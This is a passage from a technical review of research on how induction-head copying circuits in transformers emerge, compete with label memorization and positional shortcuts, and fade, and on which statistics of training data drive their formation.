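So far, all items have been equally common. Nguyen and Reddy argue that with a Zipf exponent α of 1 or less, rare items dominate the loss and memorization remains incomplete. Suppose there are a million classes and the network has memorized the 1,000 most common. With α = 1, those classes account for only about 52% of all items, so almost half of the original error remains to drive the circuit's growth. With α = 2, they account for more than 99.9%. This is because the sum of 1/r^α over all ranks r grows without limit when α is at most 1 but converges when α is larger.

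Strictly speaking, this argument holds only if there are too many classes for training to get through. In a small set, even the rarest class eventually recurs often enough for the network to memorize it. They did not test the argument, but it fits the earlier experiments, in which exponents well above 1 eliminated copying.

### Speed or capacity

Nguyen and Reddy ruled out one explanation for the effect of class count in their own network, that it learns to copy when it runs out of room to memorize labels. The network's memorizing part, trained alone, learned up to 10,000 labels almost perfectly and showed no sign of a limit at 50,000. Transformers that learned to copy at those values of K could therefore have memorized every label instead.

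Capacity does matter in other networks. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, cite a linear-attention model that Yue Lu and colleagues analyzed. That model cannot represent the memorized solution exactly, so it does not switch to that solution however much data it receives.

Gibson and colleagues found both kinds of limit in one network whose training sequences all came from K fixed ten-state Markov chains. Because the chains are fixed, the network can memorize their K tables of transition probabilities and use the sequence to work out which one applies, instead of estimating the probabilities with an induction head.

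With fewer than about 94 chains, the network went from using single-token counts to memorizing the tables, and no induction head formed. With more chains, the induction head formed first. Runs near this threshold again split into two groups. The threshold is much lower than 10,000, but each chain requires memorizing 90 independent probabilities instead of one label.

To test whether speed determines this first threshold, the researchers slowed only the learning of attention to the previous token by changing its gradient, which left the network's structure and capacity unchanged. The threshold roughly doubled. They then sped up memorization by telling the network which chain each sequence came from, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first result is stronger evidence for a race, because the second could partly reflect capacity. Telling the network the answer to half of the memorization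 task makes the task easier as well as faster to learn.

A second threshold lies at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, the network formed an induction head and later replaced it with the memorized tables. The replacement took longer as K increased, and the researchers estimated the second threshold by extrapolating to the K at which it would take infinitely long. A separate extrapolation, based on the share of chains that the network had memorized, gave about 5,000.

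They attribute this threshold to capacity. In a small model of the memorizing circuit, a wider internal representation of the chain let the network memorize many more chains. Removing one layer from the part that turns this representation into predictions reduced the number of chains it could memorize tenfold. The evidence for the second threshold is weaker than for the first, since no finite training run can show that a network would never have memorized its data.

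### A preference for simpler solutions

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same transitions without referring to circuits at all. They treat training as a gradual accumulation of evidence for one of two solutions, and assume that networks initially favor the simpler one. After t training steps, the log-odds in favor of memorizing are

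$$\eta=\gamma\,t^{\,1-s}\,\Delta\text{loss}-\Delta\text{complexity}$$

The first difference is how much lower the memorizing solution's loss is on the training data. The second is how much more complex that solution is, with complexity estimated from the compressed size of its code and data and raised to a fitted power. The exponent s reflects that networks learn less from each example as training goes on. The network's prediction is a mixture of the two solutions, weighted by these odds.

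The network generalizes early in training, when the complexity term dominates, and memorizes later, once the evidence outweighs that term. More classes make the memorizing solution more complex, which delays the switch to memorization. The required time is proportional to the ratio of the two differences, raised to the power 1/(1 − s), so it grows faster than the ratio. If s is 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio quadruples the time.

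With only three fitted numbers per setting, the formula closely matched the behavior of transformers on three tasks, including a version of Nguyen and Reddy's item-label task. On each task, the correlation between the predicted odds and where the network's outputs lay between the two solutions was at least 0.98. Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorized sooner, and the formula fit this with a weaker penalty on complexity.

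One of the tasks requires only single-token counts, and a one-layer transformer without an induction head still went from generalizing to memorizing on it. The transition alone is therefore not evidence about which circuit produced it, and the same is true of the data effects that perceptrons reproduced.

The formula depends only on K and the length of training, so it predicts the same mixture of solutions for all runs with the same data. Near the critical K, however, some real runs copy and others memorize, a split that the race between the two solutions explains. The two accounts may be compatible if simple solutions are also the ones that gradient descent learns quickly. Wurgaft and colleagues say that connecting their formula to the training dynamics of circuits is still to be done.

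In earlier work on linear regression, Allan Raventós and colleagues concluded that above a certain number of tasks, more training only brings the network closer to the generalizing solution. This seemed to support a fixed threshold, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, the network slowly drifted toward memorizing. Their finding does not contradict the second threshold of Gibson and colleagues if the network was large enough for the number of tasks, but it means that a slow drift can look like a permanent preference when training stops early.

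### Why a circuit fades after it has formed

Once the circuit works, the error that drives memorization is almost gone. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, memorization slows by a factor of e^(−c), about 1/190 for c = 5.25, but it does not stop, and the two solutions can coexist for a long time. Without further pressure, c would keep growing slowly and the circuit would remain.

Nguyen and Reddy show that regularization can remove it. Regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. If the penalty applies only to c, the loss after the circuit has formed is about

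$$A\,e^{-c}+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}c^2$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty, and A measures how poorly the network has memorized the data, starting near 1 and falling towards 0. The strength c settles where c·e^c = A/λ. With λ = 0.001, this gives the following values, along with the probability that the circuit alone would give to the right label of a new item.

| A | c | Probability of the right label |
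|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 64% |

As the network memorizes its training data better, it gains less from the circuit, and eventually the penalty outweighs the gain. The circuit fades when A has fallen to about the size of λ.

In the transformer, fading occurred when the penalty on the attention layer was larger than the penalty on the feed-forward network, and it came sooner with a larger penalty. When the query's item is missing from the context, a network that copies a label at random is confidently wrong half the time, so its average loss is about c/2. When the item is present, the loss is about e^(−c). The first loss should therefore be about −½ times the logarithm of the second, and the measured losses closely followed this prediction.

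Regularization is needed in this task because copying and memorizing can both bring the loss close to zero. In other tasks, memorizing is better in the end. Cagnetta and Christensen calculated the difference for texts whose words come from one of K fixed topics, each with its own word frequencies. A model that has memorized the topics only has to recognize which one applies, and the number of words this takes grows with the logarithm of K. A model that counts words in the context has an excess loss of about (V − 1)/(2t) after t words, where V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 64 words, the excess is about 0.03 nats after 1,000 words.

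The counting strategy comes first if there are enough topics, because the data needed to learn it does not depend on the number of topics, K. Memorizing takes about one training token for each word frequency to be learned, or K times V tokens for a vocabulary of V words. For 512 topics and 32 words, this is about 16,000 tokens. The range of dataset sizes in which a model generalizes therefore grows in proportion to the number of topics. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the counting strategy inevitably fades as the dataset grows, unless something limits the model's size or its training. Their theory is about the amount of data and does not describe how a given network changes during training. The one-layer transformers they tested also did not need induction heads.

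Singh and colleagues examined how an induction circuit fades in their two-layer transformer trained on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters. The rival strategy described earlier replaced it, with the network picking whichever label in the context its weights associate with the query's class. To track the change, they swapped the two labels in the context so that copying and the rival strategy would give different answers. The network mostly copied at first. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, after which the rival strategy dominated.

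The second layer hardly changed during this takeover. When Singh and colleagues inserted the finished second layer into earlier snapshots, the networks behaved almost exactly as before, except at the very beginning of training. The first-layer heads, however, switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The second-layer heads still found and copied a label, but they no longer selected it by the item next to it.

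In the networks Gibson and colleagues trained on Markov chains, the second layer changed instead. It stopped matching tokens and averaged over the whole sequence, while the first layer continued to attend to the previous token. The first layer probably kept doing so because recognizing a chain, unlike recognizing a label, requires information about neighboring tokens. Either half of the circuit can therefore remain intact when an induction head fades, so a researcher who tracks only previous-token heads or only second-layer heads might miss the change.

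To describe both the help and the competition between the two strategies, Singh and colleagues extended their earlier toy loss. With one component per vector, it is

$$\left[(1-uvw)^2+\mu\right](1-dvw)^2+\kappa\,u^2d^2$$

The factors v and w represent the shared second layer, u the first layer of the copying circuit, and d the first layer of the rival circuit. The last term raises the loss when u and d are both present. If copying is complete and d is zero, the loss is μ, while the rival circuit alone can reduce it to zero. In simulations where d was slower to learn, copying appeared first and then faded. With μ = 0, the rival circuit could not reduce the loss any further, and copying remained.

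This suggested a way to keep the circuit. In the usual data, the query and the matching item in the context are two different drawings of the same character, so the match is imperfect. Singh and colleagues used the same drawing for both, while still varying the drawings between sequences. Copying then persisted to the end of training, even though the network could still have memorized the labels. With the same change, a 12-layer transformer showed no sign of fading, although fading there is so slow that even the version trained on the usual data had not lost the ability completely.

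## Copying by position instead of by content

Besides memorizing labels, a network can copy by position instead of using an induction circuit. If a pattern always repeats at the same distance, the network can copy from a particular place in the sequence without checking which tokens are there. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, found that whether training favors this positional shortcut depends on how much the distances vary.

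### Two ways to find the same token

Each sequence in the task contains a trigger token followed by an output token, with random filler around them. The sequence ends with the same trigger, and the network has to predict the output token again. The output token changes at random between sequences, so the network cannot memorize which one follows a trigger. In training, the filler before the first trigger always has the same length, ℓ, as the filler between the output token and the second trigger.

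If ℓ is 6, the first trigger is at position 7, the output token is at position 8, and the second trigger is at position 15, the end of the sequence. The output token is therefore seven places before the end. An induction head finds it by matching the trigger, but if nearly every training sequence has this layout, always copying the token seven places back works almost as well.

The two rules differ on a test sequence with two filler tokens at the start and ten in the middle. The second trigger is still at position 15, but the answer is now at position 4. The induction head copies the answer, while the fixed rule copies a filler token from position 8.

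When ℓ varies across the training data, no single distance works for all sequences. But the two stretches of filler are still equally long, so the answer is always halfway through the sequence, at position (T + 1)/2 if the second trigger is at position T. A network can therefore still predict every training sequence correctly by learning the right position for each T, although this shortcut is harder to learn than when ℓ is fixed.

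### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues measure how concentrated the lengths are with the max-sum ratio:

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}$$

Here q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ. The formula divides by ℓ because longer contexts dilute the gradient signal.

| Filler lengths in training | R |
|---|---|
| Always 6 | 1.00 |
| 6 in 91% of sequences, 7 to 15 in 1% each | 0.95 |
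| 6 to 15, equally often | 0.16 |
| 16 to 25, equally often | 0.13 |

1/R works as an effective number of different lengths. It is barely above 1 for the concentrated distribution in the second row and about 6 for the spread-out distribution in the third. The last two rows both contain ten lengths, but R is lower in the row with longer lengths because its values of 1/ℓ are more alike.

### What one gradient step stores

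The theory is about a network with a single attention layer. Each position's vector has separate parts for the position, the token and the preceding token, so the input already contains what a previous-token head would provide. All weights start at zero. Training consists of one gradient step on the output weights, then one large step on the attention weights.

The output step works as in Bietti and colleagues' proof, teaching the network to predict the tokens it attends to. The attention step then increases attention from the last position to the answer's position by storing associations between the two positions' features. With ℓ = 6, it links position 15 to position 8, which is the shortcut. It also links the trigger to any position whose preceding token is that trigger, which is the matching an induction head needs.

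Only sequences with ℓ = 6 strengthen the link from position 15 to position 8. Every sequence with a given trigger strengthens that trigger's matching link, whatever the length. With n equally common triggers, the two links have strengths of roughly

$$\text{shortcut for length }\ell:\;\frac{q_\ell}{2\ell+3},\qquad \text{matching, per trigger}:\;\frac1n\sum_{\ell}\frac{q_\ell}{2\ell+3}$$

where 2ℓ + 3 is the position of the second trigger. The strongest shortcut link is therefore about nR times as strong as a matching link. The table shows the strengths for the concentrated and the spread distribution.

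| Filler lengths | Strongest shortcut | Matching, 1 trigger | Matching, 10 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 91%, 7 to 15 in 1% each | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.006 |
| 6 to 15, equally often | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.004 |

With one trigger, matching is slightly stronger than the shortcut on the concentrated data and more than six times as strong on the spread data. With ten triggers, the shortcut is stronger on both. All triggers share the shortcut, but each needs its own matching link and gets only a tenth of the examples. More triggers therefore favor the shortcut, unlike more classes in Reddy's task, which favored copying.

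### The theorem and its assumptions

Kawata and colleagues prove that there are two thresholds for R, both of order 1/n. If R is below the lower one, the trained network predicts the right token for every combination of filler lengths that fits in the context. If R is above the upper one, it fails on some sequences. The theorem gives the thresholds only up to constant factors, not as exact values for a particular network.

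A failure need not affect all sequences. In the simplified argument, a shortcut link acts only when the second trigger is at a position that was common in training. If a sequence has a total length that never occurred in training, the network has no such link for its last position, so matching may work.

The theorem assumes a vocabulary much larger than both the cube of the number of triggers and the context length times the square of the number of triggers. It also assumes filler lengths of at least four and, in its basic version, unlimited data. A second version allows limited data, but the required number of training sequences grows with the fifth power of the vocabulary size.

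Two of the simplifications matter for induction heads in ordinary networks. First, the input includes the preceding token, so the network only has to learn c and m, not p. In an ordinary network, an induction head would also need p but a shortcut would not, so the shortcut's advantage may be larger than in the theory. Second, the analysis stops after one step per set of weights, so it cannot show whether further training would replace the shortcut.

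The shortcut can bring the training loss close to zero on Kawata and colleagues' data, so there is little reason to expect a model to replace it. The outcome can differ when some training examples contradict the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on another task often stopped using a fixed-position shortcut, even when the data was highly imbalanced. In one setting, 77% of runs generalized.

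### Experiments in and out of distribution

Kawata and colleagues first trained the one-layer network on 8,192 sequences. They drew the filler lengths uniformly from a range and varied the ends of that range between 3 and 15. They then tested the network on 1,024 sequences with total lengths that had appeared in training, but moved the first trigger so that the answer was no longer halfway through the sequence. Accuracy on these sequences tended to rise as the range widened. With more triggers, the network needed a wider range, as the theory predicts.

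The attention weights changed in the same way. In a network with two triggers and a filler length of 3 in every sequence, the strongest link was from position 9 to position 5, the halfway point. When the filler length varied from 3 to 8, the positional links were weaker and the matching links dominated.

The errors were also of the expected kind. Networks trained on narrow ranges often produced the token at the halfway point. Another common error was to produce the token at the position that held the answer in the shortest training sequences, regardless of where the second trigger was. This second error occurs because the attention step also links the trigger's identity directly to positions. Both errors became rarer as the range widened.

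They then trained a three-layer transformer in a more usual way, updating all the weights together with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Its input did not include the preceding token. Training stopped once accuracy on new sequences from the training distribution passed 90%. Again, accuracy on the altered sequences depended on the range of filler lengths, and positional errors declined as the range widened, although the transition was less sharp. This experiment used a vocabulary of 32 tokens and contexts of up to 83, far outside the theorem's assumptions, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on them.

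Training stopped at 90%, so longer training might have changed the solution. The three-layer network also had only one trigger, the same token in every sequence. It could succeed by always finding whatever followed that trigger, without comparing the trigger with the current token. The tests moved familiar triggers to new positions but included no new triggers, so they do not show that the network learned to match arbitrary tokens.

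The experiments show that repetition alone is not enough to make a network copy by content. Every training sequence contained a repeated pair, but the networks learned to find it reliably in new places only when the distance between the copies varied enough during training.

### Variety costs longer contexts

Adding more lengths is an inefficient way to lower R if most of them are short. Suppose there are ten triggers and R has to be at most 1/10. If all lengths from 1 upward are equally common, the range has to extend to 12,367, because the shortest length contributes so much to the gradient. If the range starts at 10, it only has to extend to 26.

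Attention computation grows with the square of the context length, ℓ. Kawata and colleagues therefore looked for the distribution that keeps R at or below 1/n with the smallest average ℓ². That distribution uses only lengths from 1 to n, with probabilities proportional to length, so length 10 occurs ten times as often as length 1. The ratio q_ℓ/ℓ is then the same for all these lengths, and R is exactly 1/n. With ten triggers, the average ℓ² is 55, compared with 348 for equally common lengths from 10 to 26.

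This minimizes the computation per sequence but ignores how many sequences training needs. In the limited-data version of the theorem, that number grows in proportion to how many equally common lengths there are. For the output weights, it also grows with roughly the square of the typical length. The researchers note that accounting for the amount of data could change the best distribution. They also assume a threshold of exactly 1/n, which the theorem does not establish.

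### Relative positions

The network in the theory has a separate vector for every absolute position, while many current language models use relative positions. Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts models with relative positions would learn.

In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) studied which attention patterns carry over to longer inputs when a single head attends by position alone. With relative positions, a head can still attend a fixed distance back if the encoding can represent that distance. It cannot follow a rule whose distance grows with input length, such as the halfway rule. On an induction task, the network did generalize to longer inputs, because it solved the task by content.

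Relative positions should therefore make the halfway shortcut harder to learn but a fixed-distance shortcut easier. If a pair always recurs eight places later, every such sequence would strengthen the same link, wherever the pair appears in the text. Discouraging the fixed-distance shortcut in a model with relative positions would require varying the distance itself, not just the pattern's location. This is an inference from the two theories, since Han and colleagues analyze which patterns a head can represent and carry over, not which of two solutions training selects.

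Varied distances may not be enough either. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained an eight-layer transformer to copy ten random tokens after a delay, with special tokens marking what to copy and when. Models trained with delays of 15 to 25 tokens did well within that range but worse outside it, even though the context length stayed the same. Models with rotary encoding, a widely used form of relative positions, generalized worst. Models without any position encoding generalized best, although small models of this type struggled to learn the task. Wider ranges of training delays helped, with diminishing returns. The task requires counting back from a marker as well as finding it, so the failures may come from the counting. Nevermann and Gros did not examine the models' circuits.

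### Evidence from larger models

Nobody seems to have tested the max-sum ratio in language-model pretraining. The closest experiments change how much repetition the data contains or test how well finished models handle new distances.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added repeated spans of 20 random tokens to the natural text on which they trained models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. A separator token stood between the two copies, so each token recurred exactly 21 places later. The added spans increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve in-context learning. Deleting the most active induction heads did the most damage in models trained only on natural text, so the extra activity contributed less to performance.

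A positional shortcut might explain part of this result, because a head that always looked 20 places back would predict every token in the second copy. But Sabry and Belz did not vary the distance within a training run, and they attribute the result to the added spans producing more redundant heads. A positional head can also be mistaken for an induction head. On a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated twice, a head that always looks 24 places back gets a perfect prefix-matching score. Measuring the score with several repeat lengths would distinguish the two.

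Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, altered the natural training data of Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads, and many of these samples had repetitive structure, such as code and markup. Removing these samples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or suppressed the heads' formation, while duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. One influential sample was a short string repeated many times at a fixed distance. Such repetition can therefore help induction heads form when the rest of the corpus supplies variety, though the researchers did not vary the distances separately.

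Content-based copying seems to extend further in larger models. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) compared a task that requires stepping back a stated number of places with one that requires finding matching letters. Both a 12-layer transformer and existing language models could solve the letter task on substantially longer sequences. But each task largely determines which mechanism a model uses, so the comparison does not show which one a model would learn if the data allowed both.

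The best evidence that varied positions can prevent a shortcut outside toy tasks comes from search models, which turn texts into vectors to find relevant documents. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) attributes these models' preference for certain parts of a document to where the relevant passage usually appeared in training. Training on documents where the passage's position varied evenly flattened the preference and kept average performance competitive. Search models don't need an induction circuit for this task, so the equivalent test for induction heads would use a language model, hold the amount of repetition in its training data fixed, and vary only the distances between copies.

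## Repeated word pairs in language-model training

Most of the experiments so far used artificial sequences designed to reward copying. In ordinary text, repetition is irregular, and a model can lower its loss in many other ways. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Gotlieb Wilcox and Nathan Schneider trained GPT-2-style models on web pages, generated text with controlled repetition, and artificial languages to study which statistics of text matter for induction heads.

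### Updates until the heads start to form

For the first experiment, Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the context size from 4 to 2,048 tokens and the batch size (the number of sequences per weight update) from 4 to 512. In each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head. Induction heads start to form when this score begins to rise from its initial plateau. They also measured public snapshots of six Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters.

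The number of updates before the start was close to

$$\text{updates}=\frac{e^{13.26}}{(\text{batch size})^{0.37}\,(\text{context size})^{0.62}}$$

With a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With the same batch size and a context of 128 tokens, it gives about 10,200 updates, or 21 million tokens. With longer contexts or larger batches, the start therefore comes after fewer updates but more tokens.

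The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed token counts. When the researchers fitted it to four-fifths of the models, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the remaining fifth. They also trained three models for each of six combinations of batch size and context size, using different random starting values.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates, formula | Updates, observed | Tokens, observed |
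|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The observed number of updates levels off more than the formula predicts as context length and batch size grow. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates by 11%, compared with a predicted 35%. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced it by 16%, compared with a predicted 40%. The formula is probably a straight line fitted to a relationship that is curved on logarithmic axes.

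Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads started to form. Its estimated exponent was −0.003, but given the uncertainty, the start could be nearly twice as early or as late at 7 billion parameters as at 50 million. Very small models may be an exception. For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context of 2,048, the formula predicts a start at about 390 updates. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen and colleagues retrained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, and its main induction head formed between about steps 1,200 and 2,000. In the 160-million-parameter model, the strongest head had reached a score of about 0.5 by step 800.

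A model's answers improve later than its attention patterns. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to the point at which models start to complete repeated random sequences correctly. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, it gives about 9,200 updates, more than three times the figure for attention. Accuracy only counts a token once it is the model's top choice, so accuracy doesn't change when the right token rises from last place to second. In the run with a batch size of 512, the model seemed, judging by accuracy, not to have learned copying at all, but the average rank of the right token had improved abruptly.

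### Too little repetition

No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and any that formed at 32 tokens were very weak. A head with only four tokens to attend to can get a high score by chance, so Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a score at that context length would have to exceed 0.72 to count as evidence of an induction head.

Over 95% of stretches of 16 tokens or fewer contain no repeated pair of neighboring tokens, while almost every stretch of 1,024 tokens contains at least one. To separate the effect of repetition from that of context length, the researchers held the batch and context sizes fixed and selected natural passages to vary the share that contained a repeated pair.

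When a larger share of the passages contained repeats, the prefix-matching score rose faster and ended higher. With repeats in only 30% of the passages, no heads formed. Where heads did form, the share did not significantly change when they started to form. The researchers concluded that the number of tokens per update determines when heads start to form, and that repetition determines how strong they become.

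The conclusion about timing needs some caution, because the comparison covered only a handful of settings and formation did tend to start earlier with more repetition. The measure of repetition is also coarse, since a passage with one accidental repeat counts the same as a passage with twenty. In Zucchet and colleagues' recall task, repeating the pair that the model needed sped up formation by up to a factor of four.

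### Frequency and reliability

For the second experiment, Aoyama and colleagues replaced this coarse measure with two numbers, the frequency of repeats and their reliability. In the sequence "fox owl hen elk yak cat fox owl yak cat", four of the ten tokens have occurred before (the second fox, owl, yak and cat), so the frequency is 0.4. At each of these four, an induction head would predict the token that followed the first occurrence. It would correctly predict owl after fox and cat after yak, but it would wrongly predict hen after owl, and nothing follows the final cat. The reliability is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

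The researchers measured how often each of 10,000 tokens follows each of the others in web text, then used these probabilities to generate sequences of 64 tokens. In the second half of every sequence, they forced repeats to occur with a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained a two-layer model on each of 60 combinations of frequency (0.01 to 0.9) and reliability (0.1 to 0.9).

The models divided fairly cleanly into those with strong induction heads and those without. The fitted boundary is

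$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

| Frequency | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability at the boundary | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The boundary is where the fitted prefix-matching score reaches one half, so weaker heads can form below it. At a frequency of 0.1, heads appeared at a reliability of 0.3, where the fitted score is only 0.24, but none appeared at a reliability of 0.2.

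Reliability matters more than frequency in forming induction heads. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3 produces the same share of repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.3 with a reliability of 0.1, 3% of tokens, but heads formed only in the first case. At a reliability of 0.1, they did not form at any frequency.

The likely reason is that frequency determines how often a model can try copying, while reliability determines how much it gains each time. Suppose that ordinary pair statistics give the earlier successor a probability of s = 5%, and that it really returns with probability r. The most a model can save by using the context is

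$$r\ln\frac{r}{s}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-s}$$

per repeat. That is 0.32 nats for r = 0.3 but only 0.02 for r = 0.1. After multiplying by the frequencies, copying is worth about 0.032 nats per token in the first case and 0.006 in the second, a fivefold difference with the same number of repeated pairs. If the ordinary probability were 10% instead of 5%, a reliability of 0.1 would leave nothing to gain. The 5% is an assumption made for the example, and the researchers fitted their boundary without deriving it.

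### Where natural text falls

The boundary does not carry over directly to natural text. In the web corpus the researchers used for training, 64-token stretches average 0.17 in frequency and 0.07 in reliability. At that frequency, the boundary is at a reliability of about 0.30, or 0.23 after adjusting for the generated sequences having repeats only in their second half. By either figure, models trained on this text with 64-token contexts should not have formed strong heads, but heads formed in them.

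The generated data gave every token the same reliability. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether this is true of natural text, and it probably isn't. In a news story, "Merkel" may follow "Angela" every time, while the word after "the" is different nearly every time. Average reliability can therefore be low even when copying predicts the next token well after some tokens. A model can copy only after those tokens, as Bietti and colleagues' network did when its induction head responded only to the trigger characters.

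Reliability also differs between corpora. In stretches of 1,024 tokens, it averages 0.14 in the web corpus and 0.54 in the Pile, the mixed collection used to train Pythia. It depends on how text is split into tokens too. A smaller vocabulary breaks more words into pieces, and the pieces tend to recur together. On the web corpus, reliability fell from 0.17 with a 32,000-token vocabulary to 0.12 with a 128,000-token one. Singh and colleagues suspected that large vocabularies delay induction heads by making copying harder to learn, but large vocabularies may also delay them by giving the model less to copy.

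### Nine artificial languages

The third experiment varied three other properties of real text that might encourage copying. The first is local dependence, or whether a token affects which token comes next. The second is whether tokens fall into categories, such as nouns and verbs, whose members have similar successors. The third is whether token frequencies follow a Zipfian, bell-shaped or uniform distribution. Categories require local dependence, because without it all tokens have the same successors, so there are nine possible languages. As before, the researchers forced repeats with a given frequency and reliability into the sequences they generated.

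No language produced induction heads when frequency and reliability were both 0.1, but all six languages with local dependence did when both were 0.9. Close to the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only the language with local dependence, categories and a Zipfian distribution did. So the properties that make a language look natural seem to matter only when repetition is barely sufficient. That conclusion rests on one language at one setting, though the same language also stood out on other measures of copying.

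The Zipfian effect makes sense if the matching memory needs a separate entry for each token. When a few tokens account for most of the text, their entries would receive most of the training and could form sooner. The experiment did not test this interpretation.

The results for the three languages without local dependence are harder to understand. Even with both numbers at 0.9, no head in the models trained on them had a high prefix-matching score. This seems to agree with Nichani and colleagues' proof, in which the first layer learns to look back only if neighboring tokens depend on each other. But forcing pairs to repeat creates such a dependence within each sequence, whatever the underlying language. The models also did copy by other measures, since some heads strongly raised the logit of the right token and the models completed repeated sequences well.

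Aoyama and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy but suggest that these models may use another mechanism. A head might read B from a later position after an earlier layer has copied it there. The prefix-matching score would miss this, because it counts attention only to B's own position. The score is therefore better evidence that these languages did not produce the usual attention pattern than that they did not produce copying.

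### Why longer contexts help here and hurt in recall tasks

In the recall tasks of Zucchet and colleagues, doubling the number of pairs in the context delayed the formation of induction heads almost fivefold, but on web text, induction heads formed earlier with longer contexts. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to three effects of longer contexts, which put more tokens into each update, contain more repeated pairs, and add distractors that make the right token harder to find. A recall task with one relevant pair per context mostly isolates the effect of distractors, while in natural text the other two effects are stronger.

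We can check this roughly with the formula for updates by changing the context size while keeping the number of tokens per update fixed. A batch of 128 sequences of 128 tokens has as many tokens as a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024. The formula gives 4,700 updates for the short sequences and 2,800 for the long ones, so the extra repeated pairs in the long sequences seem to outweigh the extra distractors. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because refitting the formula to the six combinations with three runs each gave somewhat different exponents, which reduce it from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.3.

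Longer contexts may also stop helping beyond some length. In another series, with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, induction heads seemed to start forming later again at the longest contexts. The researchers consider it plausible, but have not established, that beyond some length, more tokens no longer improve the updates much and repeats become more reliable only slowly, so the effect of the distractors outweighs these gains. If so, the formula holds only for contexts below that length.

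With the training data fixed at a billion tokens, increasing the batch size improved the final loss up to a size of 64 and worsened it beyond that, because the model then made too few updates. Forming the heads in fewer updates therefore does not guarantee a lower final loss.

### Tracing heads to their training samples

These experiments changed average properties of the data. Chen and colleagues worked from the other end, looking for the individual samples that build a given head. They estimated each sample's effect with an influence function:

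$$\text{influence}(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

Here ℓ(z) is the model's loss on training sample z, and f measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the correct token on random repeated sequences. Both gradients are taken with respect to the head's weights only. The influence is positive if a training step on z moves those weights in a direction that raises f. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and its inverse reduces the estimated effect in directions where moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on other data.

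Scoring all the training data would have taken too much computation, so the researchers scored only the samples from the period in which the head forms. For the model with 14 million parameters, this was about a million samples. The top 10% of these samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

The influential samples were often repetitive, and removing or duplicating them in the training data of four small Pythia models changed how soon induction heads formed. The same held for previous-token heads. Scores eventually reached similar levels with and without these samples, so the samples mainly affect how fast a head forms. The head kept developing even when the researchers masked the gradients of a random 95% of all samples.

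Counting repeated pairs cannot replace the scoring of samples, because something besides the amount of repetition must make samples influential. Chen and colleagues tested this with a control set that matched the selected samples in repeated pairs and triples, subject area, and unpredictability. Inserting the control samples helped less than inserting the selected ones. Choosing samples only by their effect on the head's attention, ignoring what the head copies, also worked less well. The experiment does not identify what else matters, but two candidates are the distances between repeats and whether the model could have predicted the repeats anyway.

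Artificial data can provide some of the same benefit. The researchers had a language model extract about 900 templates from the 2,000 most influential samples and write programs that fill them with new content. Inserting the resulting data raised the final induction scores of the four models by 10 to 16%. It worked better than natural samples in quantities up to 50,000 but worse at 100,000, probably because the templates had too little variety.

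### When the samples arrive

The abrupt rise in the score does not seem to come from an abrupt change in the data. Chen and colleagues found influential samples spread evenly over the period they examined. When they filled steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training, the head benefited in each case. This fits the small models, in which a constant data distribution produces a plateau and then a sudden drop.

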